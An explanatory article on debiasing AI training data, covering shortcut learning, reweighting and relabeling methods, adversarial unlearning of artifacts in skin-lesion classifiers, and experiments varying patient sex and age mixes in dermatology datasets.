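# Removing social bias from AI training datasets: what debiasing achieves and where it fails

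## What social bias in a training dataset is, and the ways to remove it

Social bias in an AI model is a systematic difference in how the model treats or depicts groups of people, such as women and men. Much of it comes from the training dataset, the collection of photographs, sentences or records the model learns from. A program that screens job applications may favor men because the employers in its records did, and a face-recognition program may make more mistakes with the faces of a minority. Characteristics that should not unfairly affect how a model treats people, such as sex, age and skin tone, are called protected attributes.

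Debiasing means any change to the data, the training or the model that aims to reduce a bias. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collected 341 publications on debiasing classifiers alone, and sorted the methods by whether they act before, during or after training. Dataset debiasing acts before training and changes only the data. It is appealing because a model that learned its bias from data should lose it when the data is repaired. This sometimes works, but it depends a good deal on what is wrong with the data, and it is hard to check whether the repair succeeded.

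### How a classifier picks up a pattern

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into "cook" and "mechanic". It learns from examples that already have an answer, called a label. During training, the model guesses a label for each example, and the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its guesses closer to the labels. This procedure doesn't check why a guess was right, so the model can learn any pattern that reduces its errors.

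Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show this with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were. No test on pictures with the old layout could have revealed this, because a rule about shape and a rule about position give the same answers there.

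A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in the world. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospitals, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others.

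Networks sometimes rely on a feature that predicts the label less well than another does. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) introduces the term "availability" for whatever makes a network more likely to rely on a feature, apart from how well that feature predicts the label.

### Four faults that share a name

A dataset has association bias when it links an occupation or trait more strongly to one group than to another. In a hypothetical dataset, 100 photographs show cooks (70 women and 30 men) and another 100 show mechanics (30 women and 70 men). Women and men appear equally often overall, but sex still predicts the job. A model that labeled every woman a cook and every man a mechanic would be right for 140 of the 200 photographs.

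People also use the word "bias" for other faults. If only six of the photographs showed people with dark skin, the dataset would have a representation bias, and the model would have few examples of those people to learn from. If the annotators had labeled some photographs of men at a stove "mechanic" because they thought of cooking as women's work, the labels would be wrong in a consistent direction. If the photographer of the cooks had used a lens that darkens the corners of the picture, a model could learn to identify cooks by the dark corners. Those corners are an artifact, a feature of an image that comes from how it was taken and in itself has nothing to do with any group of people.

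Deleting or adding photographs could in principle correct most of these biases. Adding pictures of people with dark skin would fill the gap, whereas deleting pictures of other people would only even out the proportions. Evening out the numbers of women and men in each job would break the link between sex and job. Adding dark-cornered photographs of mechanics would stop dark corners from predicting anything, but someone would first have to notice the corners. Adding photographs would not fix prejudiced labels if the same annotators labelled them, because they would make the same mistakes.

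Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, illustrate this last point with a story about two engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's, so she collects more photographs of women, which improves the detector. Her colleague has a model that predicts job candidates' suitability from human ratings, and it finds few women suitable. He also collects more data on women, but his model doesn't improve because the new ratings are biased in the same way as the old ones.

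In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately corrupted seven datasets and tested the resulting models on unaltered data. For chest X-rays, they measured the gap between men and women in the share of real illness that the model found. The gap was 1 percentage point with the original training data, 6 points when the training data included no women, 9 when a fifth of the sick women were mislabeled as healthy, and 48 when all of them were. Removing the disadvantaged group entirely made the gap significantly wider in only two of eight comparisons. When a fifth of the group's positive labels were wrong, leaving the group out produced a smaller gap than including it in six of the eight comparisons, although most of those differences were within the variation between runs.

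Missing groups can still matter. The test data in this experiment excluded the damage that the researchers had added, but not any bias already in the original datasets. Suresh and Guttag also cite a study of ImageNet, a large photograph collection with about 45% of its images from the United States and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it recognized categories such as "bridegroom" less well in photographs from India and Pakistan. By contrast, a model trained only on images of men's lungs can apparently read most images of women's lungs.

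Association bias poses a separate problem because the photographs may be accurate. Suresh and Guttag note that women held 5% of the chief executive posts at Fortune 500 companies in 2018, but no one can determine from a dataset whether an image search for "CEO" should show that share. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, make the more general point that every method of removing bias rests on an assumption about which links between group and label are unfair, and that the same data can fit opposite assumptions.

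### What the repairs do to 200 photographs

The table shows the invented dataset after each common repair. In the row on swapped terms, every photograph also has a one-line caption, and the model learns from the captions.

| Repair | Women cooks | Men cooks | Women mechanics | Men mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Removing examples | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Reweighting | 70, weight 0.71 | 30, weight 1.67 | 30, weight 1.67 | 70, weight 0.71 |
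| Adding or synthesizing examples | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Swapping group terms | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Removing features | 70, face blurred | 30, face blurred | 30, face blurred | 70, face blurred |

Removing examples means losing 80 of the 200 photographs. Some methods are more selective. Fairway, which *FITNESS* (2023) uses for comparison, runs an experiment to find the biased data points and then removes those.

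Reweighting keeps every photograph. The training program counts a mistake on a photograph of a man cooking as 1.67 mistakes and a mistake on a photograph of a woman cooking as 0.71, so that each of the four kinds of photograph has a total weight of 50. For learning programs that cannot handle weights, *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes copying some examples and skipping others until the proportions match those that weighting would produce. Neither method adds new photographs, so the model still trains on only 30 different men cooking.

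Collecting new photographs adds information, but it requires finding 40 more men who cook and 40 more women who repair cars. Generating synthetic examples is easier, but they can be no better than their generator.

One method for text is counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of each sentence with the group terms swapped. A dataset containing "She stirs the soup" would also get "He stirs the soup". Keeping the copies grammatical and true remains a challenge, according to *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025). For example, swapping the pronoun in a sentence about a pregnancy can make it false.

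Removing features takes information out of the examples without changing how many there are. One can do this by hand, as with the blurred faces, or during training, where a second network is trained to predict the unwanted attribute and the first is trained to make that prediction fail.

Kamiran and Calders also describe a repair that changes the labels. In their example, an employer accepts four of five male applicants and two of five female applicants. The acceptance rates are 80% and 40%, a gap of 40 percentage points. The number of pairs to relabel, each with one woman and one man, is the gap times the number of men times the number of women, divided by the total number of applicants, which here is 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. So they change the label of the most promising rejected woman to accepted and that of the least promising accepted man to rejected, which leaves three of five accepted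 in each group. Relabeling makes sense for decisions that somebody may have gotten wrong, but not for facts that anyone can see in a picture. Applied to the photographs, the same formula gives 20 pairs, and 20 women at the stove would be labeled as mechanics.

Changing the data may also be less effective than changing the training. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared ten debiasing methods. On a large census task, the four that change the data could not easily reduce the gaps between groups to the lowest levels.

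### Proxies, and how to measure them

Blurring the faces in images may do little to hide people's sex, because hair, height and clothing also indicate it, and the kind of kitchen shown might too. Such features are called proxies because they carry information about a protected attribute without naming it. Proxies are also why deleting the "sex" column from a table of applicants often fails to remove the discrimination.

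To measure how strong the proxies are, researchers train a classifier to predict the attribute from the remaining data and report its AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. Because AUC measures ranking, it does not depend on the cutoff between yes and no. However, Google's *Classification*, a page for learners, recommends it for comparing models only when the dataset is roughly balanced.

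Jones and Glocker report such figures for medical images. The AUC for predicting a patient's sex was 64% from photographs of the back of the eye and 99% from chest X-rays. The AUC for predicting skin type from photographs of skin conditions was 89%.

These numbers help to explain when bad labels do damage. Write x for an image, y for the label and a for the group. Then

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) · p(a | x)

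The prediction for an image is an average of the predictions for each group, weighted by how likely the image is to come from that group. If the group is easy to recognize from the image, one weight is close to 1, and the model can learn a separate rule for that group, including its labeling errors. Otherwise, the groups have to share a rule, and correct labels in one can make up for wrong labels in the other. Jones and Glocker mislabeled a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy and found no significant loss of accuracy wherever the AUC for predicting the group was below 90%. On unbiased test data, methods that remove group information helped the disadvantaged group where the group was easy to recognize, but made predictions worse for everyone where it was hard to recognize.

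### Why a better model can get a lower score

One model trained on the 200 photographs could predict from sex alone. Another could predict from clothes and tools instead, and be right 65% of the time for each of the four kinds of photograph. Developers usually test a model on a random part of the data that they set aside beforehand, so the test set has the same 70-to-30 split. On that test, the first model would score 70% and the second 65%. On a test set with equal numbers of all four kinds, the first would score 50% and the second would still score 65%.

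Worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, reveals the problem even on the ordinary test set. It is zero for the model that uses sex, which misclassifies every man who cooks, and 65% for the other model. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) describes a training method that directly optimizes worst-group accuracy and raises it significantly, while slightly lowering average accuracy.

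Real models show the same drop. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), ordinary training on deliberately biased data gave 95.4% accuracy on celebrity faces when the test data shared the bias and 86.5% when they did not. For handwritten digits, the figures were 94.3% and 69.8%. Jones and Glocker prove more generally that if an ordinary model would have used some group information, removing it must lose something useful for prediction when the test data follow the same distribution as the training data. The model would have used that information because it helped predict the training labels, and it helps predict the test labels too.

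Prejudiced labels also distort accuracy scores. A classifier that perfectly reproduced Kamiran and Calders's corrected list of ten applicants would score only 80% against the employer's original decisions. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) argue on theoretical grounds that the familiar conflict between fairness and accuracy comes from measuring accuracy on biased data. Defrance and colleagues tested this on a rare dataset of 856 students that records both people's guesses about how each student would do at school and how the student actually did. They trained models on the guesses. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the guesses, but more accurate when measured against the actual results. This matches the theory, though it comes from one small dataset.

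Few datasets come with a second, better set of labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) points out that most collections for training models to outline objects in images lack verified outlines, and gives ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion images, as an example. A balanced test set can also make a model look fairer than it is. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compared eight ways of debiasing language models that predict income from census data. On average, the gap between groups in the rate of favorable predictions was 138% larger on a natural sample than on a balanced one.

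### Balanced data, a good score and fair treatment

It takes separate evidence to show that a dataset is balanced, that a model is unbiased on a benchmark (a standard test), and that a system is fair to people in use, though people often treat these three claims as one.

A dataset is balanced only for the attributes that someone chose to count. The repaired photographs could have equal numbers of women and men cooking and still show all the women at home and all the men in restaurants. Balancing the data also doesn't determine what the model will do. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider an image generator that should show women in each profession at the rate found in US labor statistics. Setting the share of women in the training data to that rate is not enough, and nobody yet has a theory for calculating the right share.

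A benchmark result covers only the people in the benchmark. Suresh and Guttag note that commercial face-analysis programs looked acceptable on two common test sets in which darker-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images. Failing on nearly all of those images would hardly have changed a program's overall score. The choice of groups to compare also matters, because a model can pass a comparison of women with men, and another of black people with white people, and still do badly for black women.

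Fair treatment depends on how people use a model's output. Suresh and Guttag cite risk-assessment tools in criminal justice, which estimate how likely a person is to commit a future crime. Some courts have used these estimates to help set the length of sentences. Testing how well a tool predicts crime does not show whether those sentences are fair.

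## Skin-lesion classifiers that learn from rulers, ink and hair

Dermatologists often photograph a suspicious mole through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. Many of these pictures also show a ruler, ink that a doctor used to mark the mole, hairs, bubbles in the gel under the lens, or dark corners left by the round lens. A classifier trained on such pictures to recognize melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, can learn to rely on any of these artifacts if they are more common with one diagnosis than with another. Rulers and ink are easy to see and label, so researchers can use skin images to test how well debiasing works when they know, or think they know, what the bias is.

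### Diagnosing lesions that are covered up

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, tested how much a classifier needs to see the lesion. They used 2,594 images from the ISIC Archive, a public collection from clinics in several countries, and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. They trained networks on the whole images and on three versions that hid progressively more. In the first, they painted the lesion black but left its outline. In the second, they covered the lesion with a black box, which hid the outline. In the third, they enlarged the box to cover about 70% of the image, which also hid the size of most lesions. They tested each network on images altered in the same way as its training images.

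The AUC was 86.3% on whole ISIC images and still 71.1% with the large box. A control network trained and tested on completely black images scored 50%, the same as guessing. Networks trained on ISIC images and tested on the Atlas scored 71.5% with the large box, so the effect is not limited to one collection, although the two may share some biases.

Bissoto and colleagues compared these results with a benchmark in which 157 German dermatologists had scored 67%. The comparison is loose because the dermatologists looked at 100 other images, from the ISIC Archive, and scores depend heavily on the choice of images. A standard seven-point checklist for melanoma scores 91.7% on the Atlas, probably because its editors picked many of the cases as clear teaching examples. The networks had also been trained on images from the same source as the test, and the dermatologists saw only photographs, not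 the patients. It is safer to compare the results with 50%, the score expected from guessing, and that comparison shows that something outside the lesion predicts the diagnosis.

Artifacts may not explain all of this, however. The large box grew when a lesion didn't fit under it, so it still revealed the size of the biggest lesions, and its position showed where the lesion was. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020) repeated the experiment with a neutral background, replacing every pixel outside the lesion with the average of the training images at that position. The table gives the AUC on ISIC images.

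| What remains of the lesion | Original background | Averaged background |
|---|---|---|
| Whole lesion | 86.3% | 81.5% |
| Outline only | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| Black box over the lesion | 77.1% | 67.0% |
| Black box over about 70% of the image | 71.1% | 59.8% |

In the bottom right cell, the network gets almost no information except the size and position of the box, but it does better than guessing. Roughly half of the 21-point advantage over guessing therefore seems to come from the background. Some of that contribution could be legitimate, because the skin around a lesion can help with diagnosis.

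### Seven suspects with weak alibis

To find out what in the background was responsible, Bissoto and colleagues labeled all 2,594 ISIC images and 872 Atlas images by hand for seven artifacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches stuck to the skin. Networks can easily detect these artifacts. Separate classifiers the team trained to detect each one in ISIC images scored between 85% and 98%.

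But none of the artifacts is a strong predictor of the diagnosis by itself. In slides that accompany the paper, Bissoto and colleagues report correlations with malignancy ranging from −0.13 for patches to 0.10 for rulers, with ink at −0.07 and gel bubbles at 0.01. A correlation of 0.10 would result if rulers appeared in 55 of 100 malignant images and 45 of 100 benign ones.

The researchers offer two explanations. A network might combine many weak clues into a strong one, or it might rely on features that no one thought to label, such as differences between cameras too slight for people to see. They think the second explanation is more likely, though both could be true. Unlabeled features would be a problem for anyone trying to debias the data, because all the methods the researchers went on to test need either a list of artifacts or an outline of the lesion.

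### Trap sets

A debiased model may well score lower on an ordinary test, where artifacts still help. Bissoto and colleagues therefore divided the images into what they call trap sets. In the training images, they strengthened the links between artifacts and diagnosis. The correlation between rulers and malignancy, for instance, rose to 0.41, about as strong as the link between sex and job in the invented photographs of cooks and mechanics. In the test images, they reversed the links. A model that ignored the artifacts should do about as well as usual on this test, while one that relied on them should fail, and could even score below 50%, because artifacts linked to malignancy in training would now be linked to benign lesions.

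### How "Learning Not to Learn" works

The team then tried to remove the bias with Learning Not to Learn, an adversarial debiasing method. Such methods use an opposing network during training to remove unwanted features.

The network's feature extractor turns the image into a list of numbers, called features. A diagnosis head uses the features to predict whether the lesion is malignant. Seven artifact heads use the same features, each to predict whether a particular artifact is present.

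Training begins with the extractor and the diagnosis head alone, which learn to classify lesions in the usual way for 100 passes through the data. Then the artifact heads join in for another 100. Ordinary training works with gradients, which tell the program how the error would change if it slightly increased one of the network's internal numbers. The program moves each number in the direction that reduces the error. It does this for the artifact heads too, so they get better at spotting rulers and hair. But when their gradients reach the extractor, the program reverses the sign, so the extractor changes in the direction that makes the artifact heads worse. For an internal number θ of the extractor, each step is

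θ ← θ − η · (∂L/∂θ − 0.3 · Σₖ ∂Lₖ/∂θ)

Here L is the error of the diagnosis head, Lₖ is the error of the head for artifact k, and η is the step size. The factor of 0.3 is the weight given to unlearning. Suppose that increasing θ slightly would reduce the diagnosis error at a rate of 2 and the ruler head's error at a rate of 10, and would not affect the other heads. The bracket is then −2 + 0.3 × 10 = 1, so the program decreases θ. This removes some information that helped the diagnosis a little, because the same information helped the ruler head much more.

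If this works, the artifact heads predict no better than chance, even though they are trained to be as accurate as possible, and the diagnosis head has to use features that don't reveal the artifacts.

### What happened on the trap test

Bissoto and colleagues tested the method on the trap set, on dermoscopic images from Atlas, and on Atlas's "clinical" images, which are ordinary photographs of the same lesions. For comparison, they trained networks on images with the averaged background. The figures are AUCs.

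| Method | Network | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | Inceptionv4 | 52.6% | 78.5% | 63.4% |
| Averaged background | Inceptionv4 | 55.8% | 72.4% | not tested |
| Learning Not to Learn | ResNet152 | 54.5% | 78.4% | 70.1% |
| No debiasing | ResNet18 | 44.7% | 72.2% | 65.8% |
| Averaged background | ResNet18 | 62.4% | 70.5% | not tested |
| Learning Not to Learn | ResNet18 | 51.4% | 76.0% | 68.2% |

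The debiased networks did little better than guessing on the trap test, and the researchers concluded that debiasing methods were not ready for skin lesions. The most encouraging result was on clinical photographs, where the AUC rose from 63.4% to 70.1%, but those two figures come from different networks, so debiasing may not account for the whole gain. When ResNet18 was used both with and without debiasing, the gain on clinical photographs was only 2.4 points, about the size of the variation between runs. The same network gained 3.8 points on dermoscopic Atlas images and 6.7 on the trap test. The method therefore reduced the network's dependence on artifacts but did not come close to eliminating it.

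Averaging the background, a much cruder method, gave the best trap-test result, 62.4% with ResNet18. But it lowered both networks' scores on dermoscopic Atlas images, and it can't remove a hair or bubble on top of the lesion.

More data didn't help either. The team tried again with 25,331 images from a larger ISIC collection, using their artifact detectors to label them automatically, and saw no improvement. They also tried attaching the artifact heads later in the network and making them deeper. In the original design, each artifact head was a single layer, while the diagnosis head contained half of the main network, so the diagnosis head might have been able to use artifact information that the simpler heads missed. But deeper artifact heads didn't improve the results, so that can't be the whole explanation.

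### Ink and rulers, one at a time

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, got more encouraging results with the same method. They built on work by Winkler and colleagues (2019), who had tested a classifier on 130 lesions, each with and without surgical ink. The ink lowered the AUC and caused many more false alarms. Cropping it out helped, but an experienced dermatologist had to do it to avoid losing important parts of the image.

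Winkler's classifier was proprietary, so Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei built their own biased classifiers. They took a training set of 35,574 ISIC images, deleted every benign lesion with ink, and made 20 copies, each with small random changes, of every malignant lesion with ink. They did much the same for rulers in a separate experiment. They then tested the classifiers on Winkler's 130 lesions, each shown without artifacts, with ink, and with rulers they had pasted in.

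Besides Learning Not to Learn, they tried a method called Turning a Blind Eye, which trains the extractor to push the artifact head toward giving "ink" and "no ink" equal probability. They also combined the two methods. The figures are again AUCs.

| Training | Ink experiment, plain images | Ink experiment, inked images | Ruler experiment, plain images | Ruler experiment, images with rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
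| Ordinary | 99.0% | 90.2% | 99.9% | 83.1% |
| Learning Not to Learn | 99.1% | 95.7% | 99.7% | 87.4% |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 99.8% | 91.7% | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| Combination | 99.8% | 94.9% | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Learning Not to Learn recovered about five-eighths of the AUC lost to ink, but only a quarter of the AUC lost to rulers. The combined method recovered about three-quarters of the loss from rulers. None of the methods noticeably reduced performance on plain images. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei conclude that these methods can reduce both biases but are not a perfect solution, because the artifacts still lowered the scores.

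### Do the two studies disagree?

Their conclusions sound opposed, but the experiments asked for different things.

 

Bissoto and colleagues tried to remove seven artifacts at once, using a separate network head for each, and suspected that others remained. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, who removed one artifact that they had planted themselves, point out that the earlier study never tested the seven heads separately, so some may have interfered with others. Their own results are consistent with this, because a single head that unlearned the type of camera worked better overall on images from other sources than any pair of heads.

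The tests also differ in how heavily they penalize a biased model. In the trap test, artifacts suggest the wrong diagnosis, whereas in the ink test every lesion has ink, so the ink gives no information about the diagnosis. If ink raised every lesion's score by the same amount, the ranking and therefore the AUC would not change, although many harmless lesions might now be classified as malignant. The ink test can therefore make a model look less biased than it is. The 130 lesions are also easy ones, which an ordinary network classifies almost perfectly when there is no ink.

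So the studies are compatible. Adversarial training can weaken a network's reliance on one artifact that someone has identified and labeled. There is much less evidence that it works on a real collection, which has many overlapping artifacts and perhaps some that nobody has noticed. No one seems to have trained with one head at a time and tested on the trap sets, which would show which difference between the studies matters most.

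### Better scores on the trap test

Two years later, part of the same team did much better in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2022). The team grouped the training images by which artifacts they contained and whether the lesion was malignant. Seven artifacts and two diagnoses allow 256 groups, of which more than 90 contained images. The team then trained the network with GroupDRO, the method that optimizes worst-group accuracy, to prevent poor performance on rare groups such as benign lesions with rulers. On the hardest trap test, this raised the AUC from 58% to 68%.

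They also changed the test images, replacing everything around the lesion with random noise and enlarging the lesion to fill the frame. Together, the two steps gave 74%. The noise alone took an ordinary, biased network from 58% to over 72%. That network must have learned a good deal about lesions even from heavily skewed data, but relied on the artifacts instead when they were present.

The improvement did not carry over reliably to images from other sources. On four outside test sets, GroupDRO helped mainly where the artifacts resembled those in the training images, such as the dark corners in the PH2 set. Adding the noise step helped consistently on only one set, which contained ink markings, and lowered the scores on the other three. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to avoid a known list of artifacts but not to rely on medically meaningful features.

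*Test-Time Selection for Robust Skin Lesion Analysis* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2023) describes another method, which works without retraining the network but requires a person to mark a few points on the lesion and a few on the artifacts in each image. The program scores each of the network's final features by how strongly it responds at the lesion points and how weakly at the artifact points, keeps the top 10% and sets the rest to zero. With 20 points of each kind, the AUC on the hardest trap test rose from 58.4% to 75.0%, and with one point of each kind it rose to 72.2%. The method is quick, but a person still has to recognize the artifact.

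### Repairing the images themselves

These methods change how a model is trained or used. Some researchers have instead added images to the dataset. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) reports that a network tended to classify images with dark corners as melanoma, and that pasting artificial dark corners onto images reduced these false alarms in experiments.

Generating whole new images is riskier. Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022), in *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, trained image generators on ISIC data and counted the artifacts by hand. Dark frames appeared in 251 of 1,000 real malignant images and 57 of 1,000 real benign ones. One generator, trained on both diagnoses together, put frames in 365 malignant images and 84 benign ones. The frames on its benign images were almost invisible, while those on malignant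 images were large and black, so the link between frames and malignancy had become stronger than the counts alone show. Rare artifacts such as dust and paper labels disappeared.

Synthetic training images can make the same bias better or worse, depending on the generator that produced them. Mikołajczyk and colleagues pasted frames onto 7,530 test images and counted how often a classifier changed its answer. After training on real images, the average was 129 times. Adding malignant images from a generator trained on both benign and malignant lesions raised it to 223, while adding images from a generator trained only on malignant lesions lowered it to 59. The effect of synthetic data on bias therefore has to be tested.

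### Where the problem stands

In his 2024 talk *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis*, Bissoto repeated that making models robust to artifacts had not made them more robust in general. He also showed results from a 2019 ISIC competition, in which the entries found on average 70% of melanomas but only 53% of those with pen markings. He attributed the gap to pen marks being more common with other diagnoses in the training images. In Winkler's experiment, ink had the opposite effect and made harmless lesions look malignant to the classifier. The direction of the bias depends on the image collection, so a fixed adjustment can't correct for ink.

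More recent work has concentrated on detecting bias. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) used a program to group test images by their appearance and the model's predictions, without any labels for artifacts or patients. In one group of 738 skin images, 721 of them benign, the model was right only 5% of the time. Comparing patients by recorded traits such as age and sex had revealed much smaller gaps in performance. Some of this difference comes from the method itself, because grouping images by prediction tends to put false alarms together when malignant lesions are rare. The method can still point researchers to images that nobody had thought to check.

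An audit can also easily attribute a network's predictions to the wrong artifact. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a network on skin images, then audited it with images in which they had pasted a picture of a microscope lens onto some melanomas. The network had never seen this artifact in training, so it could not have learned to rely on it. A common auditing method, which tests whether a simple classifier can detect the artifact from the network's features, still gave it up to 12% of the total importance. Their proposed method, which accounts for correlations in the audit images, gave it less than 1%. This matters for adversarial debiasing too, because its artifact heads also measure whether an artifact can be detected from the features rather than whether the diagnosis depends on it.

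The artifacts are still in the data. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) lists dark corners, hair, ink and rulers among the defects of the ISIC 2019 images. *CAMEO* (2026) describes a system that uses heat maps to show which parts of an image a network relies on. The system has to blank out the upper right of these maps because they keep highlighting a ruler there.

### From rulers to people

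Neither the 2019 nor the 2020 study measured how well the classifiers worked for different groups of patients, so their results bear on social bias only by analogy. The analogy is good in some respects. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether it is a ruler or a patient's sex, and researchers have used the same adversarial methods on both. If a network finds substitutes for a removed ruler, it will probably also find proxies for a removed protected attribute. Success against one targeted bias probably will not guarantee success against others. Bissoto and colleagues warn in their 2022 study that removing a single bias may not be enough for fair skin-lesion analysis.

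The analogy is weaker when it comes to what debiasing should achieve. A ruler has no effect on the disease, so an ideal classifier would give the same answer with or without it. Skin tone changes how a lesion looks, and a classifier that discarded all information about it might do worse for some patients. In his talk, Bissoto drew separate diagrams of the causes of the two biases. The artifact diagram includes how a hospital takes its pictures and whether it contributes to the dataset. The skin-tone diagram includes the patient's race and access to health care, which can affect who gets a diagnosis and therefore the labels. Unlearning an attribute doesn't correct missing diagnoses or supply pictures of patients who are missing from the data.

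Social bias is also harder to test for, because researchers can photograph a lesion with and without ink but can't photograph the same melanoma on a different person. Results from trying to remove ruler bias therefore don't show that removing a social bias is impossible or that a classifier is fair.

Artifacts can become a social problem if they affect some groups more than others. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) drew blue and purple dots, like a surgeon's ink, on computer-generated pictures of lighter and darker skin. They showed these to OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a small open model that accepts images and text. The dots made it more likely to answer "malignant" for both skin types. When the researchers added example cases to the prompt, the dots affected its answers only for darker skin. They suggest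 that ink may have been distributed differently among the examples for each skin type. Averaging the results over all patients could have hidden this difference.

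## Adding more varied patients to skin-image datasets

If a skin-cancer classifier works badly for patients who were rare in its training data, the obvious fix is to add more images of such patients. Experiments with more varied data have closed some gaps in accuracy but not others. For skin tone, it is often hard to tell whether a gap has closed, because researchers don't reliably know which patients have dark skin.

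### Seven mixes of women and men

In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) varied the mix of patients to test how much it matters. They started with 81,155 images from the ISIC Archive and kept 35,884 lesions after removing duplicates, repeat images of the same patient and records with missing information. Of the malignant lesions, 4,062 came from men and 3,012 from women.

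To choose images from this pool, they used linear programming, a mathematical method for maximizing or minimizing a quantity within given limits. They maximized the number of malignant lesions while requiring equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions, a chosen ratio of women to men, and equal numbers of patients above and below 60 for each sex. A random sample would have met these conditions only approximately.

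The team made seven training sets of about 3,500 images each, ranging from all men to all women. They built each set five times with different random choices and trained three kinds of network on each version, for 105 experiments in total. The ordinary network learned only to diagnose. The "reinforcing" network also learned to predict the patient's sex, on the theory that learning two tasks produces more general features. The adversarial network was trained to diagnose from features that don't reveal the patient's sex, much as other networks had been trained to ignore rulers in the images. The team tested every network on equal numbers of women and men.

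Overall AUCs were between 79% and 85%, and no kind of network was clearly best. The table shows which sex the ordinary network diagnosed better, and how well the reinforcing network predicted sex. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. It is 0 for perfect predictions, 0.25 for always predicting 50%, and 1 for being certain and wrong every time.

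| Women in the training data | Ordinary network did better for | AUC for predicting sex | Brier score, women | Brier score, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | men | not measured | not measured | not measured |
| 5% | men | 64.4% | 0.959 | 0.001 |
| 25% | men | 68.2% | 0.730 | 0.028 |
| 50% | neither | 73.2% | 0.234 | 0.238 |
| 75% | neither | 69.1% | 0.040 | 0.645 |
| 95% | neither | 61.2% | 0.001 | 0.948 |
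| 100% | women, by less | not measured | not measured | not measured |

Adding women to a mostly male dataset removed the gap between men and women. Reinforcing and adversarial training added little. All three networks performed better for men when men were the majority. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that the reinforcing network failed there because it had too few women to learn from. The Brier scores support this, showing that with 5% women, it labeled nearly every patient a man. In the balanced and mostly female sets, the ordinary network had no gap to repair. The adversarial network did worse for women than for men when 75% of the training patients were women.

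Both alternatives did remove the gap in the all-female set. But the adversarial network had no sex differences to unlearn there, so some other difference between the networks must explain the result.

It is also odd that a training set with 5% men was enough for equal performance on both sexes, while one with 5% women was not. Raumanns and colleagues think the networks overfit to visual cues specific to men. Or men's lesions in this archive may be somewhat easier to classify, which would fit most of the pattern but not the equal performance with the balanced set.

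These comparisons rest on five runs each, and the 2026 paper shows the AUCs for women and men only as plots, without significance tests. The team's earlier study of five of the mixes, *Dataset Distribution Impacts Model Fairness* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2024), tested for significance. It found that the ordinary network performed significantly worse for women when men were the majority, but it used a lenient significance threshold of p ≤ 0.1.

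### Younger patients did better under every mix

The results for age were different. Raumanns and colleagues divided patients into five age groups, from 50 and under to over 80, and built a mostly young, an evenly spread and a mostly old training set, each with equal numbers of women and men. They trained three kinds of network on five versions of each set, for a total of 45 experiments. Whatever the mix, the networks did best on the youngest group, and accuracy generally fell with age. With the even mix, AUCs for patients over 60 were mostly below 85%.

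The mostly old set had 2,348 training images, including about 820 of patients over 80 and about 120 of patients aged 50 or under, yet the networks trained on it still did better on the younger group. Training on the even mix instead of the mostly young one improved results for patients in their seventies. But having about seven times as many images of the oldest patients did not make up for whatever makes older skin harder to read. Raumanns and colleagues suspect wrinkles, pigment changes and altered blood vessels, which can hide the signs of disease.

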